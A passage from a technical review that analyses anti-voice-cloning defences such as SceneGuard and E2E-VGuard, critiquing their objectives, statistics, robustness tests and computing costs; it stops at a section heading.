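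Cong and colleagues got better results still with a model they had trained beforehand on clean and noisy speech, with each recording tagged as one or the other. During that training, an extra classifier tried to detect noise from the model's internal features, and the model learned to produce features that didn't reveal it. They then fine-tuned the model on the noisy recordings with the tag set to "noise" and switched the tag to "clean" to generate speech. Similarity was 0.95 for the women and 0.93 for the men, so the noise had almost no effect. Their model is old, and newer ones may react differently to noise, but the experiment shows that an attacker could either clean the recordings or train a model to handle the noise.

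### How SceneGuard adds the background

A sound classifier first labels the setting of the recording. If its confidence is below 0.6, the user supplies the label. SceneGuard then picks a clip at random from a library of 50,000, with 5,000 for each of ten urban scenes. Each clip lasts three seconds, and the program loops or cuts it to match the speech. The protected recording is

x′(t) = x(t) + γ·m(t)·n(t)

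where x is the speech, n is the background clip and γ is the noise strength. The mask m(t) lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the background is present at each moment.

SceneGuard chooses γ and m together by minimising

L = λ_SIM·sim(e(x′), e(x)) + λ_REG·(‖∇m‖² + γ²)

Here e is the ECAPA-TDNN speaker encoder, sim is cosine similarity, and ∇m is the change in the mask from one sample to the next. The first term moves the protected recording's embedding away from the original's. The second, with λ_REG = 0.01, discourages loud noise and abrupt changes in the mask.

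This objective resembles AntiFake's, with one encoder instead of four. It has no term for how a text-to-speech model learns, although Sang and Liu present SceneGuard as a defence against training. Two optional terms would penalise transcription errors and a background that no longer matches the scene, but they switched both off, so the match depends entirely on the choice of clip. Their test recordings are audiobooks, which have no obvious scene, such as a street or airport, for the background to match.

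The SNR limits are

10 ≤ 10·log₁₀(P_x / P_n′) ≤ 20

where P_x is the power of the speech and P_n′ is the power of the background after applying γ and m. To enforce them, the program keeps γ between

γ_min = √(P_x / (100·P_n)) and γ_max = √(P_x / (10·P_n))

where P_n is the power of the original clip. If the speech and the clip are equally powerful, γ can range from 0.1 to 0.316. With the mask at 1 throughout, these values give SNRs of exactly 20 and 10 dB. But the formulas for γ leave out the mask. A mask of 0.5 halves the amplitude of the background, which raises the SNR by 6 dB and shifts the range to 16–26 dB.

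The mask starts near 0.5 and probably stays close to it. SceneGuard computes the mask as m = 1/(1 + e^(−m̃)) and adjusts m̃(t) over 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. Its optimiser, Adam, usually moves a value by no more than the learning rate at each step, so m̃ can move by about 0.5 in total, which keeps the mask between roughly 0.38 and 0.62. Sang and Liu say that optimisation concentrates the noise where it is most effective, for example in pauses, but a mask confined to this range can do little of that. By the same estimate, the background gets no louder than an SNR of about 17 dB.

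The clips also come from a public collection, so an attacker who knew the method could search it for the matching clip and subtract that clip, which would be easier if the mask is almost constant. Sang and Liu exclude this attack from their threat model by assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the protection.

### A training test without training

In their main experiment, Sang and Liu compared the speaker embeddings of protected recordings with those of the clean originals. They describe this as a test against fine-tuning, with BERT-VITS2 as the reference model, but they didn't fine-tune any model, because they lacked the computing power. They used 100 training samples and 40 test samples from LibriTTS and don't give the number of speakers.

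| Recording | SIM to the clean original | WER | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 | 0.00% | 1.00 |
| With uniform random noise | 0.965 | 5.82% | 0.97 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.968 | 5.28% | 0.98 |
| With unoptimised scene sound | 0.972 | 3.2% | 0.989 |
| Protected by SceneGuard | 0.945 | 2.77% | 0.99 |

The clean SIM of 1.000 is a recording's similarity to itself. Sang and Liu present it as the result of training on clean data, but real clones are much less similar to the speaker. In SafeSpeech's experiments, VITS clones from clean recordings scored 0.652. The WERs were also measured on the recordings, not on clones made from them.

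SceneGuard's recordings have a similarity score of 0.945, not far below the 0.974 of AttackVC's recordings, which hardly affected VITS clones. If a VITS clone lost similarity in the same proportion as SceneGuard's recordings, its score would fall from 0.652 to about 0.62, far above SafeSpeech's threshold of 0.25. Fine-tuning might amplify the effect, since even random noise made VITS clones noticeably less similar in SafeSpeech's tests, but only a fine-tuning experiment could show whether it does.

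Sang and Liu's statistics don't show whether SceneGuard works better than ordinary noise, because they report no test comparing the two. They report p < 10⁻¹⁵ from a permutation test, which shuffles the results at random and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. But with the 10,000 shuffles they used, the p-value can't be much below 1 in 10,000. They also report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.18, meaning the difference is about twice the typical spread of the scores. Both figures compare SceneGuard with clean recordings, whose similarity to themselves is always 1, so almost any audible noise would give a significant result.

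### The effect beside ordinary background noise

Without optimisation, scene sound changed the voice slightly less than Gaussian or uniform noise did, so matching the scene didn't improve protection. It may have kept the words clearer, as the lower WER suggests. SceneGuard's extra protection comes from optimisation, which lowered SIM from 0.972 to 0.945. The difference is small, and the comparison favours SceneGuard because it optimises against the same encoder that measures SIM.

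Part of the difference could simply be loudness. Sang and Liu also tried other SNR limits:

| SNR limits | SIM | STOI | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 dB | 0.921 | 0.942 | 8.2% |
| 10–20 dB | 0.945 | 0.986 | 3.6% |
| 15–25 dB | 0.968 | 0.993 | 1.8% |
| 20–30 dB | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.9% |

Lowering the SNR limits from 15–25 dB to 10–20 dB reduced SIM by 0.023, nearly as much as optimisation did. The optimised and unoptimised versions had the same limits, but within them the optimiser could lower similarity just by turning up the background. Sang and Liu don't give the SNR that each version actually reached, so we can't tell whether optimisation produced a better mask or just a louder one.

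SceneGuard includes a zero-shot test with real clones. Protection reduced the clones' average similarity from 0.618 to 0.588, and the share scoring above 0.7 from 20.0% to 13.3%, which would be consistent with a drop from six clips to four out of 30. The typical protected clone still scored far above SafeSpeech's threshold.

*RVCBench* found larger drops in similarity with ordinary background noise at 10 dB, from 0.63 to 0.51 for CosyVoice and from 0.69 to 0.57 for Qwen3-TTS. SceneGuard's background was probably quieter, and the speakers and models may differ, so this doesn't prove optimisation is useless. Background noise makes zero-shot clones worse but doesn't prevent them. Even with the louder noise, the average clone's similarity stayed above 0.25 for 19 of the 22 models.

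### The removal tests

Sang and Liu processed the protected recordings in five ways and again compared them with the clean originals.

| Processing | SIM |
|---|---|
| None | 0.937 |
| MP3 at 128 kbps | 0.901 |
| MP3 at 64 kbps | 0.899 |
| Spectral subtraction | 0.745 |
| Low-pass filter at 3,400 Hz | 0.704 |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 0.688 |

*SceneGuard* concludes that the last three operations strengthen the protection. But these operations would also change an unprotected recording. *RVCBench* put unprotected clones through a simulated telephone line, which samples sound at 8 kHz and removes frequencies above 3,400 Hz. Measured with the same type of encoder, their similarity to the unprocessed versions fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. SceneGuard's scores after filtering and downsampling are within that range, so the processing alone could account for them.

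Spectral subtraction, which estimates steady noise and subtracts it, has a similar problem. Sang and Liu acknowledge that it leaves artefacts that further distort the speaker embedding, so a lower score doesn't show that the background survived. The MP3 results are more favourable to SceneGuard, since compression evidently didn't bring the recordings closer to the originals, as expected from the argument for audible sound.

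None of the five tests uses a neural denoiser or a separation model. This omission is serious because Sang and Liu justify their approach by citing DEMUCS's success against SafeSpeech, but never run DEMUCS on their own recordings.

### How the protected speech sounds

In a separate usability test, the words in the protected recordings remained clear, with an intelligibility score (STOI) of 0.986 and a word error rate of 3.60% (95% confidence interval: 1.40% to 6.43%). The PESQ score for sound quality was 2.03, well below the 3.0 threshold that Sang and Liu set. They still call this quality acceptable and recommend SceneGuard for everyday recordings, not studio work.

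PESQ isn't an ideal measure here because it compares the protected recording with a clean one, so it penalises added background even if listeners would find it natural. Sang and Liu's case depends on people accepting the added sound as part of the scene, but they didn't test this with any listeners.

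## E2E-VGuard: corrupting the automatic transcript

To fine-tune a text-to-speech model, an attacker needs a transcript of every recording. The POP experiments and most of those in SafeSpeech used the correct transcripts that come with research collections such as LibriTTS. Recordings taken from social media usually have no transcripts, so the attacker runs a speech recogniser on them. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targets this step by perturbing a recording so that the recogniser transcribes it as a different sentence. The attacker then trains on text that doesn't match the sound.

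The perturbation is an adversarial example used for the same purpose as an unlearnable example. The attacker doesn't train the recogniser, so the perturbation has to cause a transcription error only once, and the false text then stays in the training data throughout fine-tuning.

### Where attackers get their transcripts

"E2E" stands for "end-to-end", here meaning that the attacker supplies only audio. GPT-SoVITS nearly fits this description. The documentation in RVC-Boss' *GPT-SoVITS-WebUI* has users slice the audio, optionally denoise it, run a recogniser, proofread the transcripts and then fine-tune, with as little as one minute of speech. For English, the recogniser is a version of Whisper large-v3. Users can easily skip the proofreading, which the *GPT-SoVITS local training+inference tutorial* marks as optional.

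Commercial services differ in whether they transcribe the audio themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, ByteDance's service transcribes the uploaded audio and trains on the result. StepFun runs a recogniser only if the customer leaves out the transcript, and recommends including it. Alibaba Cloud and SiliconFlow require a transcript when a customer uploads a reference clip for CosyVoice2, an open model that both companies host. Their customers could still paste in a recogniser's output, but they would be more likely to notice an error.

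### How a false transcript spoils training

The search VITS uses to align a transcript's phonemes with the recording returns an alignment even if the transcript is wrong. Suppose the speaker says "He made for the door" and the transcript reads "Some birds fly south". VITS might match the "s" of "some" to the "h" of "he". In the next recording, with another false transcript, it might match "s" to a vowel. The model can't learn a consistent sound for "s" this way, and it gradually loses the pronunciation it had before fine-tuning.

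### What E2E-VGuard optimises

The objective has three parts:

L(x′) = L_asr(x′) + α·L_fea(x′) + β·L_psy(x′)

The program lowers it over 500 iterations, with α = 500, β = 0.005 and the usual radius of 8/255.

The first part is the recogniser loss:

L_asr(x′) = F(ASR(x′), y_t)

Here y_t is the false text and F is the loss function for the chosen recogniser. The main experiments use Wav2vec2, which assigns a probability to each letter and to a blank in every short frame of sound. Its CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all frame sequences that spell the text after merging repeats and dropping blanks. For the text "a" and two frames, those sequences are "aa", "a" then blank, and blank then "a". If each frame gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and the blank 0.9, the total is 0.19 and the loss is 1.66. If the perturbation raises the probability of "a" to 0.6 in both frames,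 the total is 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

Zhang and colleagues choose a readable false text because gibberish might alert the attacker. If the false text is too short for the recording, the end of the real sentence can remain in the transcript.

The second part protects the timbre and comes in two forms. The untargeted form moves the recording away from the speaker's own voice:

L_fea(x′) = Σᵢ CS(Eᵢ(x), Eᵢ(x′)) + CS(M(x), M(x′))

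The targeted form moves it towards a recording x_t of a dissimilar speaker:

L_fea(x′) = −Σᵢ CS(Eᵢ(x_t), Eᵢ(x′)) − CS(M(x_t), M(x′))

CS is cosine similarity, and the five encoders Eᵢ form an ensemble like AntiFake's. Four come from text-to-speech models (VITS, GPT-SoVITS, CosyVoice and StyleTTS 2), and the fifth is WavLM, which Zhang and colleagues use as a speaker verification system. M computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compactly describe the spectrum's shape in each frame. The targeted form takes its false text from the words spoken in x_t. The untargeted form uses a random passage of the same length as the real transcript.

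The third part keeps the perturbation quiet where people would hear it:

L_psy(x′) = (1/F) Σ_f max(0, p_δ(f) − θ_x(f))

In this formula, F is the number of frequencies, p_δ(f) is the level of the perturbation at frequency f, and θ_x(f) is the masking threshold, the level below which the speech hides the perturbation. If the perturbation exceeds the threshold by 6 dB at one of four frequencies and stays under it at the others, the loss is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues also add ‖x′ − x‖₂, which grows with the overall strength of the perturbation. E2E-VGuard penalizes the perturbation instead of setting a fixed limit as Silence-the-Mimic does, so the perturbation may become audible where that lowers the other losses enough.

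The algorithm printed in E2E-VGuard has the same flawed update as SafeSpeech's. Here too, the published results must have come from a different update, because removing the masking and strength penalties lowered the SNR from 18.5 to 12.9 dB.

### Models that learn from tokens

Twelve of the 16 open models in the study contain a language model. Typically, a tokeniser converts speech into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of sound patterns. The language model learns to predict the tokens, much as a chatbot predicts words, and a separate generator turns them into sound. The language model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the correct token, not on how closely two mel-spectrograms match. A defender who lowers a reconstruction loss may therefore have little influence on what the language model learns.

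Rounding causes another difficulty. Suppose a tokeniser rounds a feature to 0 or 1, and the clean recording has a value of 0.3. A perturbation that raises the value to 0.45 leaves the token at 0, but one that raises it to 0.55 changes the token to 1. The rounding step also has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so the defender can't use the gradient to work out how to adjust the perturbation.

A further problem, according to Pal and colleagues, is that diffusion models, and language models that predict an audio compressor's codes, often handle the speaker's identity as part of generating the speech, so there may be no separate embedding to shift.

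E2E-VGuard changes the features of the recording before they reach the model. Zhang and colleagues included the MFCC term so that the tokeniser would produce different tokens, but they didn't count how many tokens changed or test the objective without that term. The false transcript bypasses the tokeniser because it corrupts the text in the training pair.

### Results after fine-tuning

The main experiment used LibriTTS recordings of one speaker, and the attacker transcribed them with Wav2vec2, the recogniser that the defender had targeted. Llasa-1B and Llasa-8B are speech models built on Llama language models. Each cell gives the clones' WER and SIM, and the POP column is for noise covering the entire recording.

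| Model | Clean | AntiFake | POP | SafeSpeech | E2E-VGuard, untargeted | E2E-VGuard, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 3.4% / 0.685 | 28.8% / 0.149 | 40.3% / 0.268 | 44.8% / 0.339 | 66.5% / 0.123 | 94.8% / 0.284 |
| CosyVoice | 4.3% / 0.700 | 7.8% / 0.232 | 10.3% / 0.259 | 8.6% / 0.459 | 21.6% / 0.091 | 72.1% / 0.375 |
| Llasa-1B | 3.2% / 0.643 | 22.4% / 0.250 | 27.3% / 0.280 | 9.4% / 0.288 | 75.0% / 0.155 | 63.9% / 0.442 |
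| Llasa-8B | 7.4% / 0.643 | 15.5% / 0.284 | 34.6% / 0.297 | 17.0% / 0.269 | 80.2% / 0.134 | 89.5% / 0.310 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 1.9% / 0.731 | 3.6% / 0.283 | 7.8% / 0.298 | 5.2% / 0.366 | 45.8% / 0.082 | 54.7% / 0.229 |
| VITS | 7.8% / 0.710 | 41.5% / 0.257 | 55.8% / 0.149 | 105.5% / 0.180 | 95.7% / 0.106 | 125.3% / 0.245 |

The untargeted form had the lowest similarity (SIM) on every model. The targeted form usually garbled the words more, but four of its six SIM scores were above the 0.25 threshold, and its average of 0.314 was about the same as SafeSpeech's. The untargeted form is the better choice for a speaker who wants to protect their timbre.

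SafeSpeech's results support the argument about tokens. Training on its recordings ruined VITS, but CosyVoice and the two Llasa models still produced fairly clear speech. This may be partly because the attacker trained Llasa through adapters and for only two epochs. POP's original fixed patch had almost no effect on any model, and even VITS clones had a WER of only 13.3% and a SIM of 0.685.

VITS is also the only model here whose results isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The other five still need a reference clip when they generate speech, and an attacker who has only protected recordings must use a protected clip. The low similarity on those models may therefore come partly from the reference clip. On VITS, SafeSpeech produced a higher WER than the untargeted form of E2E-VGuard, so E2E-VGuard's clearest advantage is on newer models.

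The defence uses encoders from four of the six models, which makes those four easier to protect against. It uses none from the two Llasa models, but the untargeted form still reduced their similarity to 0.155 and 0.134, which is good evidence that the timbre protection transfers.

In E2E-VGuard's comparison, SafeSpeech's perturbation had an SNR of 7.6 dB, whereas the SafeSpeech paper reported about 16 to 18 dB. The update printed in the SafeSpeech paper would give roughly the lower figure for speech at a typical level, so the two papers' results may come from different versions of SafeSpeech. E2E-VGuard's SNR was 18.5 dB in the untargeted form and 20.5 dB in the targeted one.

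Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned VITS and GPT-SoVITS on the speakers of CMU ARCTIC. The clones trained on protected recordings averaged a WER of 103.0% and a SIM of 0.144. For Chinese, they fine-tuned GPT-SoVITS on the THCHS30 dataset, with Whisper-base as the recogniser, and report that the protection also works.

### Cloning from a single clip

The automatic transcript also matters in zero-shot cloning, because many models take the text of the prompt as input. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models without fine-tuning them.

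| Model | Clean | AntiFake | SafeSpeech | E2E-VGuard, untargeted | E2E-VGuard, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-TTS | 3.5% / 0.674 | 3.7% / 0.147 | 5.5% / 0.244 | 4.5% / 0.196 | 2.7% / 0.441 |
| FireRedTTS-1S | 1.4% / 0.655 | 3.2% / 0.276 | 6.1% / 0.339 | 6.5% / 0.226 | 40.3% / 0.367 |
| Step-Audio-TTS | 2.5% / 0.579 | 2.4% / 0.206 | 5.8% / 0.334 | 8.2% / 0.008 | 3.2% / 0.128 |
| Spark-TTS | 1.3% / 0.666 | 4.2% / 0.243 | 23.9% / 0.144 | 33.4% / 0.174 | 72.5% / 0.260 |
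| XTTS-v2 | 1.3% / 0.555 | 7.1% / 0.193 | 13.5% / 0.230 | 5.8% / 0.173 | 3.0% / 0.455 |
| FishSpeech | 1.8% / 0.497 | 8.5% / 0.178 | 21.3% / 0.197 | 9.7% / 0.127 | 7.6% / 0.218 |
| Dia-1.6B | 4.5% / 0.581 | 5.5% / 0.283 | 58.7% / 0.250 | 83.2% / 0.208 | 35.8% / 0.248 |

Zhang and colleagues claim that the untargeted form protects timbre best on all seven models, but AntiFake did better on Index-TTS and SafeSpeech did better on Spark-TTS. Still, the untargeted form was the only method to stay below 0.25 on every model. It affected the words much less. Its average WER of 21.6% comes mostly from Dia and Spark-TTS, and WER was below 10% on the other five models. A false transcript for a single prompt evidently does less harm than false transcripts throughout a training set.

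Three more models, F5-TTS, E2-TTS and VALL-E X, treat the prompt as an example to continue and have no speaker encoder. Their similarity was 0.52 to 0.68 with clean prompts. The untargeted form reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.18, and AntiFake, which optimises only speaker embeddings, reduced it to between 0.25 and 0.28. AntiFake therefore works better on models without a speaker encoder than its design suggests, probably because the perturbation changes how the voice itself sounds. With the targeted form, the WER reached 70.0% on F5-TTS and 84.9% on E2-TTS, compared with 10.8% and 7.1% with the untargeted form. The length of the false text might explain this gap, since only the untargeted form matches it to the real transcript. A model that estimates the speaking rate from the prompt would get it wrong if the text were the wrong length.

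### Commercial services

Zhang and colleagues uploaded protected recordings to the cloning services of ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax. The average similarity of the clones fell from 0.689 to 0.203, and their WER rose. The services are realistic targets because the defender knew neither the recogniser nor the speech model. But the study doesn't compare E2E-VGuard with other defences on these services, and the published samples for them use only the untargeted form.

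It is also unclear how much this tested fine-tuning. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Voice Cloning API Reference*, from April 2026, describes a service that clones a voice from 10 to 20 seconds of audio without training, and MiniMax's published model takes the voice from a prompt. The drop in similarity shows that the timbre protection can affect closed systems, but not that a false transcript corrupted a training run.

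### If the attacker uses another recogniser

Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment with six more recognisers, making a new perturbation for each.

| Recogniser attacked | VITS clones | GPT-SoVITS clones |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 99.6% / 0.144 | 101.1% / 0.088 |
| Whisper small | 94.0% / 0.164 | 103.5% / 0.138 |
| Whisper medium | 126.3% / 0.171 | 109.7% / 0.173 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 84.6% / 0.163 | 66.5% / 0.164 |
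| Conformer | 105.1% / 0.126 | 81.8% / 0.180 |
| CitriNet | 89.5% / 0.137 | 59.9% / 0.302 |

The method evidently works on recognisers of several designs, including the large Whisper model that GPT-SoVITS uses for English. The figures for Whisper medium may be inflated, because the same recogniser also measured the clones' WER. If a clone reproduced traces of the perturbation, the recogniser could mistranscribe words that a person would understand.

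A defender has to choose one recogniser without knowing which one the attacker will run, and this experiment doesn't test what happens when the two differ. Zhang and colleagues considered attacking several recognisers at once but decided against it because of the extra computation. They also report no error rates for the training transcripts, so readers can't tell how often the recogniser produced the false text. An attacker could transcribe the same clip with two recognisers and compare the results, which would take very little effort and expose any false text that only one of them produced.

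### Denoising and re-recording

Denoising removed much of the pronunciation protection but left most of the timbre protection. With a neural denoiser, the WER was 34.1% for VITS clones and 23.1% for GPT-SoVITS clones, and SIM was 0.261 and 0.243. Spectral gating left the WER higher, at 51.0% and 32.0%. Cleaner audio and more accurate transcripts could both have improved the clones' pronunciation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

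Converting the recordings to mel-spectrograms and back, which hardly affected SafeSpeech, lowered the WER from 96.7% to 55.6% on VITS and from 69.1% to 35.2% on GPT-SoVITS. MP3 compression lowered it to 82.4% and 41.9% on the same models. Many websites compress uploaded audio, so the MP3 result matters even without a determined attacker. Similarity stayed below 0.25 in all 13 tests of this kind.

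The perturbation also worked after protected clips were played aloud and re-recorded. Zhang and colleagues played ten protected clips on a laptop in a quiet room, recorded them on phones about a metre away and fine-tuned GPT-SoVITS on the recordings. The clones averaged a WER of 72.6% and a SIM of 0.068, compared with 16.8% and 0.485 for unprotected clips recorded in the same way.

### What listeners understood

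Thirty-six volunteers heard three clones for each method and judged whether each clone matched its text. They judged that the text matched for all the clones made from clean recordings, 99.1% of those made from recordings protected with AntiFake, and 89.8% of those made from recordings with POP's noise throughout. For E2E-VGuard, the figure was 50.9% with the untargeted form and 8.3% with the targeted form. The test didn't include SafeSpeech.

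These results are a reason to interpret WER with caution. The POP clones sounded terrible, rated 0.85 out of 5 for quality, but listeners who had the text in front of them could nearly always follow the words. With E2E-VGuard's clones, people heard something other than the intended sentence, so the clones would be of little use to a fraudster. Three clips per method is a small sample, though the difference between 90% and 8% is very large.

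The volunteers also rated the protected recordings themselves, giving the untargeted form 3.52 and real speech 4.79. These ratings contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that people can't hear the noise.

### When the attacker corrects the text

An attacker can also transcribe the recordings by ear. Correcting the transcript of ten minutes of speech doesn't take long, and GPT-SoVITS has a proofreading page for this. Someone who only skims the transcripts may miss a false text that reads well, but anyone who plays a clip while reading along will notice it. For speeches and broadcasts, the correct text is often already online.

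Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-SoVITS with correct transcripts to measure how much protection remains. They report a WER of 39.7% and a SIM of 0.161 for the targeted form, and 73.8% and 0.278 for the untargeted form. These labels are probably swapped. The untargeted form has the lower similarity in every other fine-tuning comparison, and as labelled, correct transcripts made its clones harder to understand. If the labels are swapped, correct transcripts reduce the WER from 66.5% to 39.7% for the untargeted form and from 94.8% to 73.8% for the targeted form, while similarity hardly changes.

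Using the correct text therefore removes only part of the pronunciation protection, and the timbre protection remains. The ablation study, which removed parts of the objective in turn, is consistent with this. All its figures are for the untargeted form.

| Version | VITS clones | GPT-SoVITS clones | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.7% / 0.106 | 66.5% / 0.123 | 18.5 dB |
| Without the masking and strength penalties | 119.2% / 0.101 | 90.4% / 0.081 | 12.9 dB |
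| Recogniser loss only | 101.4% / 0.177 | 65.4% / 0.409 | 15.1 dB |
| Timbre loss only | 94.9% / 0.102 | 49.1% / 0.124 | 13.7 dB |

The timbre loss alone garbled VITS's output as thoroughly as the complete objective did, but its perturbation was louder, so the recogniser loss may contribute more than it appears to from the table. On GPT-SoVITS, the recogniser loss did little to change the timbre, leaving similarity at 0.409.

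Zhang and colleagues tested correct transcripts only with GPT-SoVITS, whose encoder is in the defender's ensemble. They didn't measure how intelligible speech from CosyVoice, StyleTTS 2 or the Llasa models would be with correct transcripts. SafeSpeech and AntiFake, which don't rely on a false transcript, garbled the words less on those four models than on GPT-SoVITS and VITS, so correcting the transcript may help an attacker most on those four.

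## Training-time and zero-shot protection compared: objectives, costs and coverage

E2E-VGuard was designed to stop both kinds of cloning, but most of the other systems were designed to stop one. In the table, "identity" means disguising the voice and "usability" means garbling the speech. The last column lists the main attacks that each system's developers tested.

| System | What the defender optimises | Model used for the search | Target | Main attacks tested |
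|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | Speaker embedding, moved towards another speaker's | One speaker encoder | Identity | Zero-shot voice conversion |
| AntiFake | Speaker embedding, moved away from the speaker's or towards another's | Four speaker encoders | Identity | Zero-shot |
| Silence-the-Mimic | Speaker embedding, moved towards another speaker's within a masking limit | The attacked model's encoder, or three open models against ElevenLabs | Identity | Zero-shot |
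| POP | Reconstruction loss | VITS, MB-iSTFT-VITS or GlowTTS | Usability | Fine-tuning |
| SafeSpeech | Reconstruction loss, and the output's distance from noise | BERT-VITS2 or MB-iSTFT-VITS | Both | Both |
| SpeechShield | Harmonics, spectral flatness and the surrogate's fit to the recording | BERT-VITS2 | Both | Fine-tuning |
| SceneGuard | Speaker embedding, changed by background sound | ECAPA-TDNN | Identity | Zero-shot, though designed against training |
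| E2E-VGuard | False transcript, speaker embeddings and spectral features | A speech recogniser and five encoders | Both | Both |

### One pass or many updates

A defender who perturbs a recording to fool a speaker encoder can check the result by running the protected clip through the encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and measuring how far the embedding has moved. If the cloner's encoder is similar, it will compute a similarly wrong embedding. Zero-shot cloning takes the voice from a single pass through the encoder, so the perturbation only has to shift that one embedding.

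In fine-tuning, the weights change in response to the perturbation:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ, x + δ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t updates and η for the size of each step. These updates can cancel the error that a perturbation causes in the speaker embedding. Suppose a model multiplies the embedding by a weight θ, and an output of 2 corresponds to the victim's voice. With an embedding of 1 and θ = 2, the output is correct. If a perturbation moves the embedding to 0.5, a model with fixed weights outputs 1, which is somebody else's voice. But if the recording still sounds like the victim, the training target stays at 2, and fine-tuning corrects the shift by raising θ to 4, because 4 × 0.5 = 2. AntiFake also changes how the recording sounds, which moves the target too.

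Ideally, the defender would choose δ for its effect on the final weights. That would require calculating how a change in δ alters every update, each of which depends on the one before. In SafeSpeech's experiment with one speaker, the model trained on about 107 recordings 100 times each, for a total of roughly 10,700 passes. Repeating such a run for every step of the defender's search would be far too slow.

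POP and SafeSpeech therefore do their search on a frozen model, as AntiFake does. AntiFake measures an embedding that some attackers' models never compute, whereas POP and SafeSpeech measure a loss that many attackers will minimise throughout training. Their perturbations can therefore keep influencing the weights after training has changed them. This is a reasonable assumption, but neither method calculates the effect over the course of training.

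### Where the two kinds of protection overlap

Zhang and colleagues also used recordings protected by SafeSpeech as prompts for five zero-shot models, none of which had been used to compute the perturbation. With F5-TTS, the cloned speech's similarity to the speaker fell from 0.885 for clean prompts to 0.094 for protected ones. The protection was least effective against FishSpeech, where similarity was 0.301. That is above SafeSpeech's threshold of 0.25, so the average FishSpeech clone still counts as successful.

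The starting value for F5-TTS is surprisingly high, above the 0.859 that SafeSpeech reports between its protected recordings and the originals. In the E2E-VGuard tests, three models including F5-TTS scored only 0.52 to 0.68 with clean prompts. The low final score is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to SPEC's noise terms, which steer the surrogate's output towards noise. They say this conceals information about the speaker and so protects the recording in both settings. If so, the zero-shot clones should be noisy and hard to understand. SafeSpeech reports only their similarity, but in E2E-VGuard's main zero-shot test, clones made from recordings protected with SafeSpeech were fairly clear on six of the seven models, even though the perturbation was unusually loud.

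The noise terms may still help in some other way. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by repeating the zero-shot experiment with the reconstruction loss alone and with random noise. The comparison with Gaussian noise in *RVCBench* suggests that loudness isn't the whole explanation. The perturbation may also distort features that many speech models rely on, whatever their design. F5-TTS may be especially vulnerable because it continues the prompt, including any noise in it.

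AntiFake can also lower similarity after fine-tuning, so both methods can disguise the voice whether or not the attacker fine-tunes. However, SafeSpeech's strong effect on clarity mostly disappears without fine-tuning.

### How long protection takes to compute

Published running times are hard to compare because they come from different clips, numbers of steps and versions of each method. The hardware is at least similar, since POP and SafeSpeech were timed on a single Nvidia A800, and AntiFake and Silence-the-Mimic on a single A100, a closely related data-centre processor.

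| Method | Time per clip | Length of clip | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| POP, fixed patch | 1.86 s | 8.2 s on average | 200 |
| POP, random segments | 1.88 s | 8.2 s on average | 200 |
| All VITS losses, fixed patch | 2.15 s | 8.2 s on average | 200 |
| POP, whole recording | 7.13 s | 8.2 s on average | 200 |
| Reconstruction loss on BERT-VITS2 | 4.0 s | Not stated; the set averages 4.5 s | Not stated |
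| All BERT-VITS2 losses | 10.3 s | Not stated; the set averages 4.5 s | Not stated |
| SafeSpeech, according to Liu and colleagues | About 23 s | 5 s | 180 |
| SafeSpeech, live playback | 10.6 s | About 5 s | Not stated |
| AntiFake, timed by Xu | 38–58 s | Not stated | 1,000 |
| AntiFake, shortened run timed by Xu | 2.6–5.1 s | Not stated | 80 |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 1.0–4.0 s | Not stated | 80 |

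Lowering only the reconstruction loss saved Zhang and colleagues 14% of the time on VITS and 61% on BERT-VITS2. The larger saving makes sense because BERT-VITS2 has eight generator losses instead of five, and some of the extra ones require additional networks. Covering the whole recording adds far more time to POP than optimising the other losses would. Even so, POP needs only 0.87 seconds of computing per second of speech, or about 52 minutes for an hour of recordings.

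The 4.0 seconds for BERT-VITS2 covers the reconstruction loss without SPEC's noise terms, so it isn't the time for complete SafeSpeech protection. By Liu and colleagues' figure, SafeSpeech needs 4.6 seconds of computing per second of speech, or more than four and a half hours for an hour of recordings. The live-playback time is also hard to reconcile with the 4.0 seconds. MB-iSTFT-VITS, the surrogate in that test, is smaller than BERT-VITS2 (81 million parameters against 105 million), yet the search took over twice as long. The number of steps probably differed, since Zhang and colleagues say they optimised the noise until it performed well.

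Xu reports that Silence-the-Mimic was up to 45.3 times as fast as VoiceGuard on one voice conversion model. It was 15 to 38 times as fast as AntiFake at its official setting of 1,000 steps, but only 1.59 times as fast on average when both methods ran for 80 steps. Most of its speed advantage over AntiFake therefore comes from needing fewer steps.

Running AntiFake for more steps improved the sound of the protected recordings but weakened the protection. Against GPT-SoVITS, one verifier rejected 91.2% of clones after 80 steps and 72.6% after 1,000, while the recordings' predicted quality score rose from 2.80 to 3.25. The same trade-off appeared on all four models. Silence-the-Mimic enforces its limit after every step, so it doesn't need a long run to improve the sound. Xu adjusted the weight of AntiFake's penalty by hand, so other settings might give a different balance.

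SpeechShield saves time by not starting from random noise. Liu and colleagues first learn a meta-perturbation, a shared starting point for all of one speaker's clips. They start each clip in a batch from the current value θ, optimise its perturbation to δⱼ, and then move θ part of the way towards the average:

θ ← θ + β·(1/N)·Σⱼ(δⱼ − θ)

For example, if θ = 0, β = 0.5 and the optimised values for two clips are 0.2 and 0.4, the new θ is 0.15. A new clip then needs only ten steps. SpeechShield also searches in a compressed representation of the speech, which has fewer values to adjust than the waveform. Liu and colleagues report that SpeechShield is up to 13 times as fast as the best existing methods, but this requires a meta-perturbation already prepared from other recordings of the speaker.

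### Protection while someone is speaking

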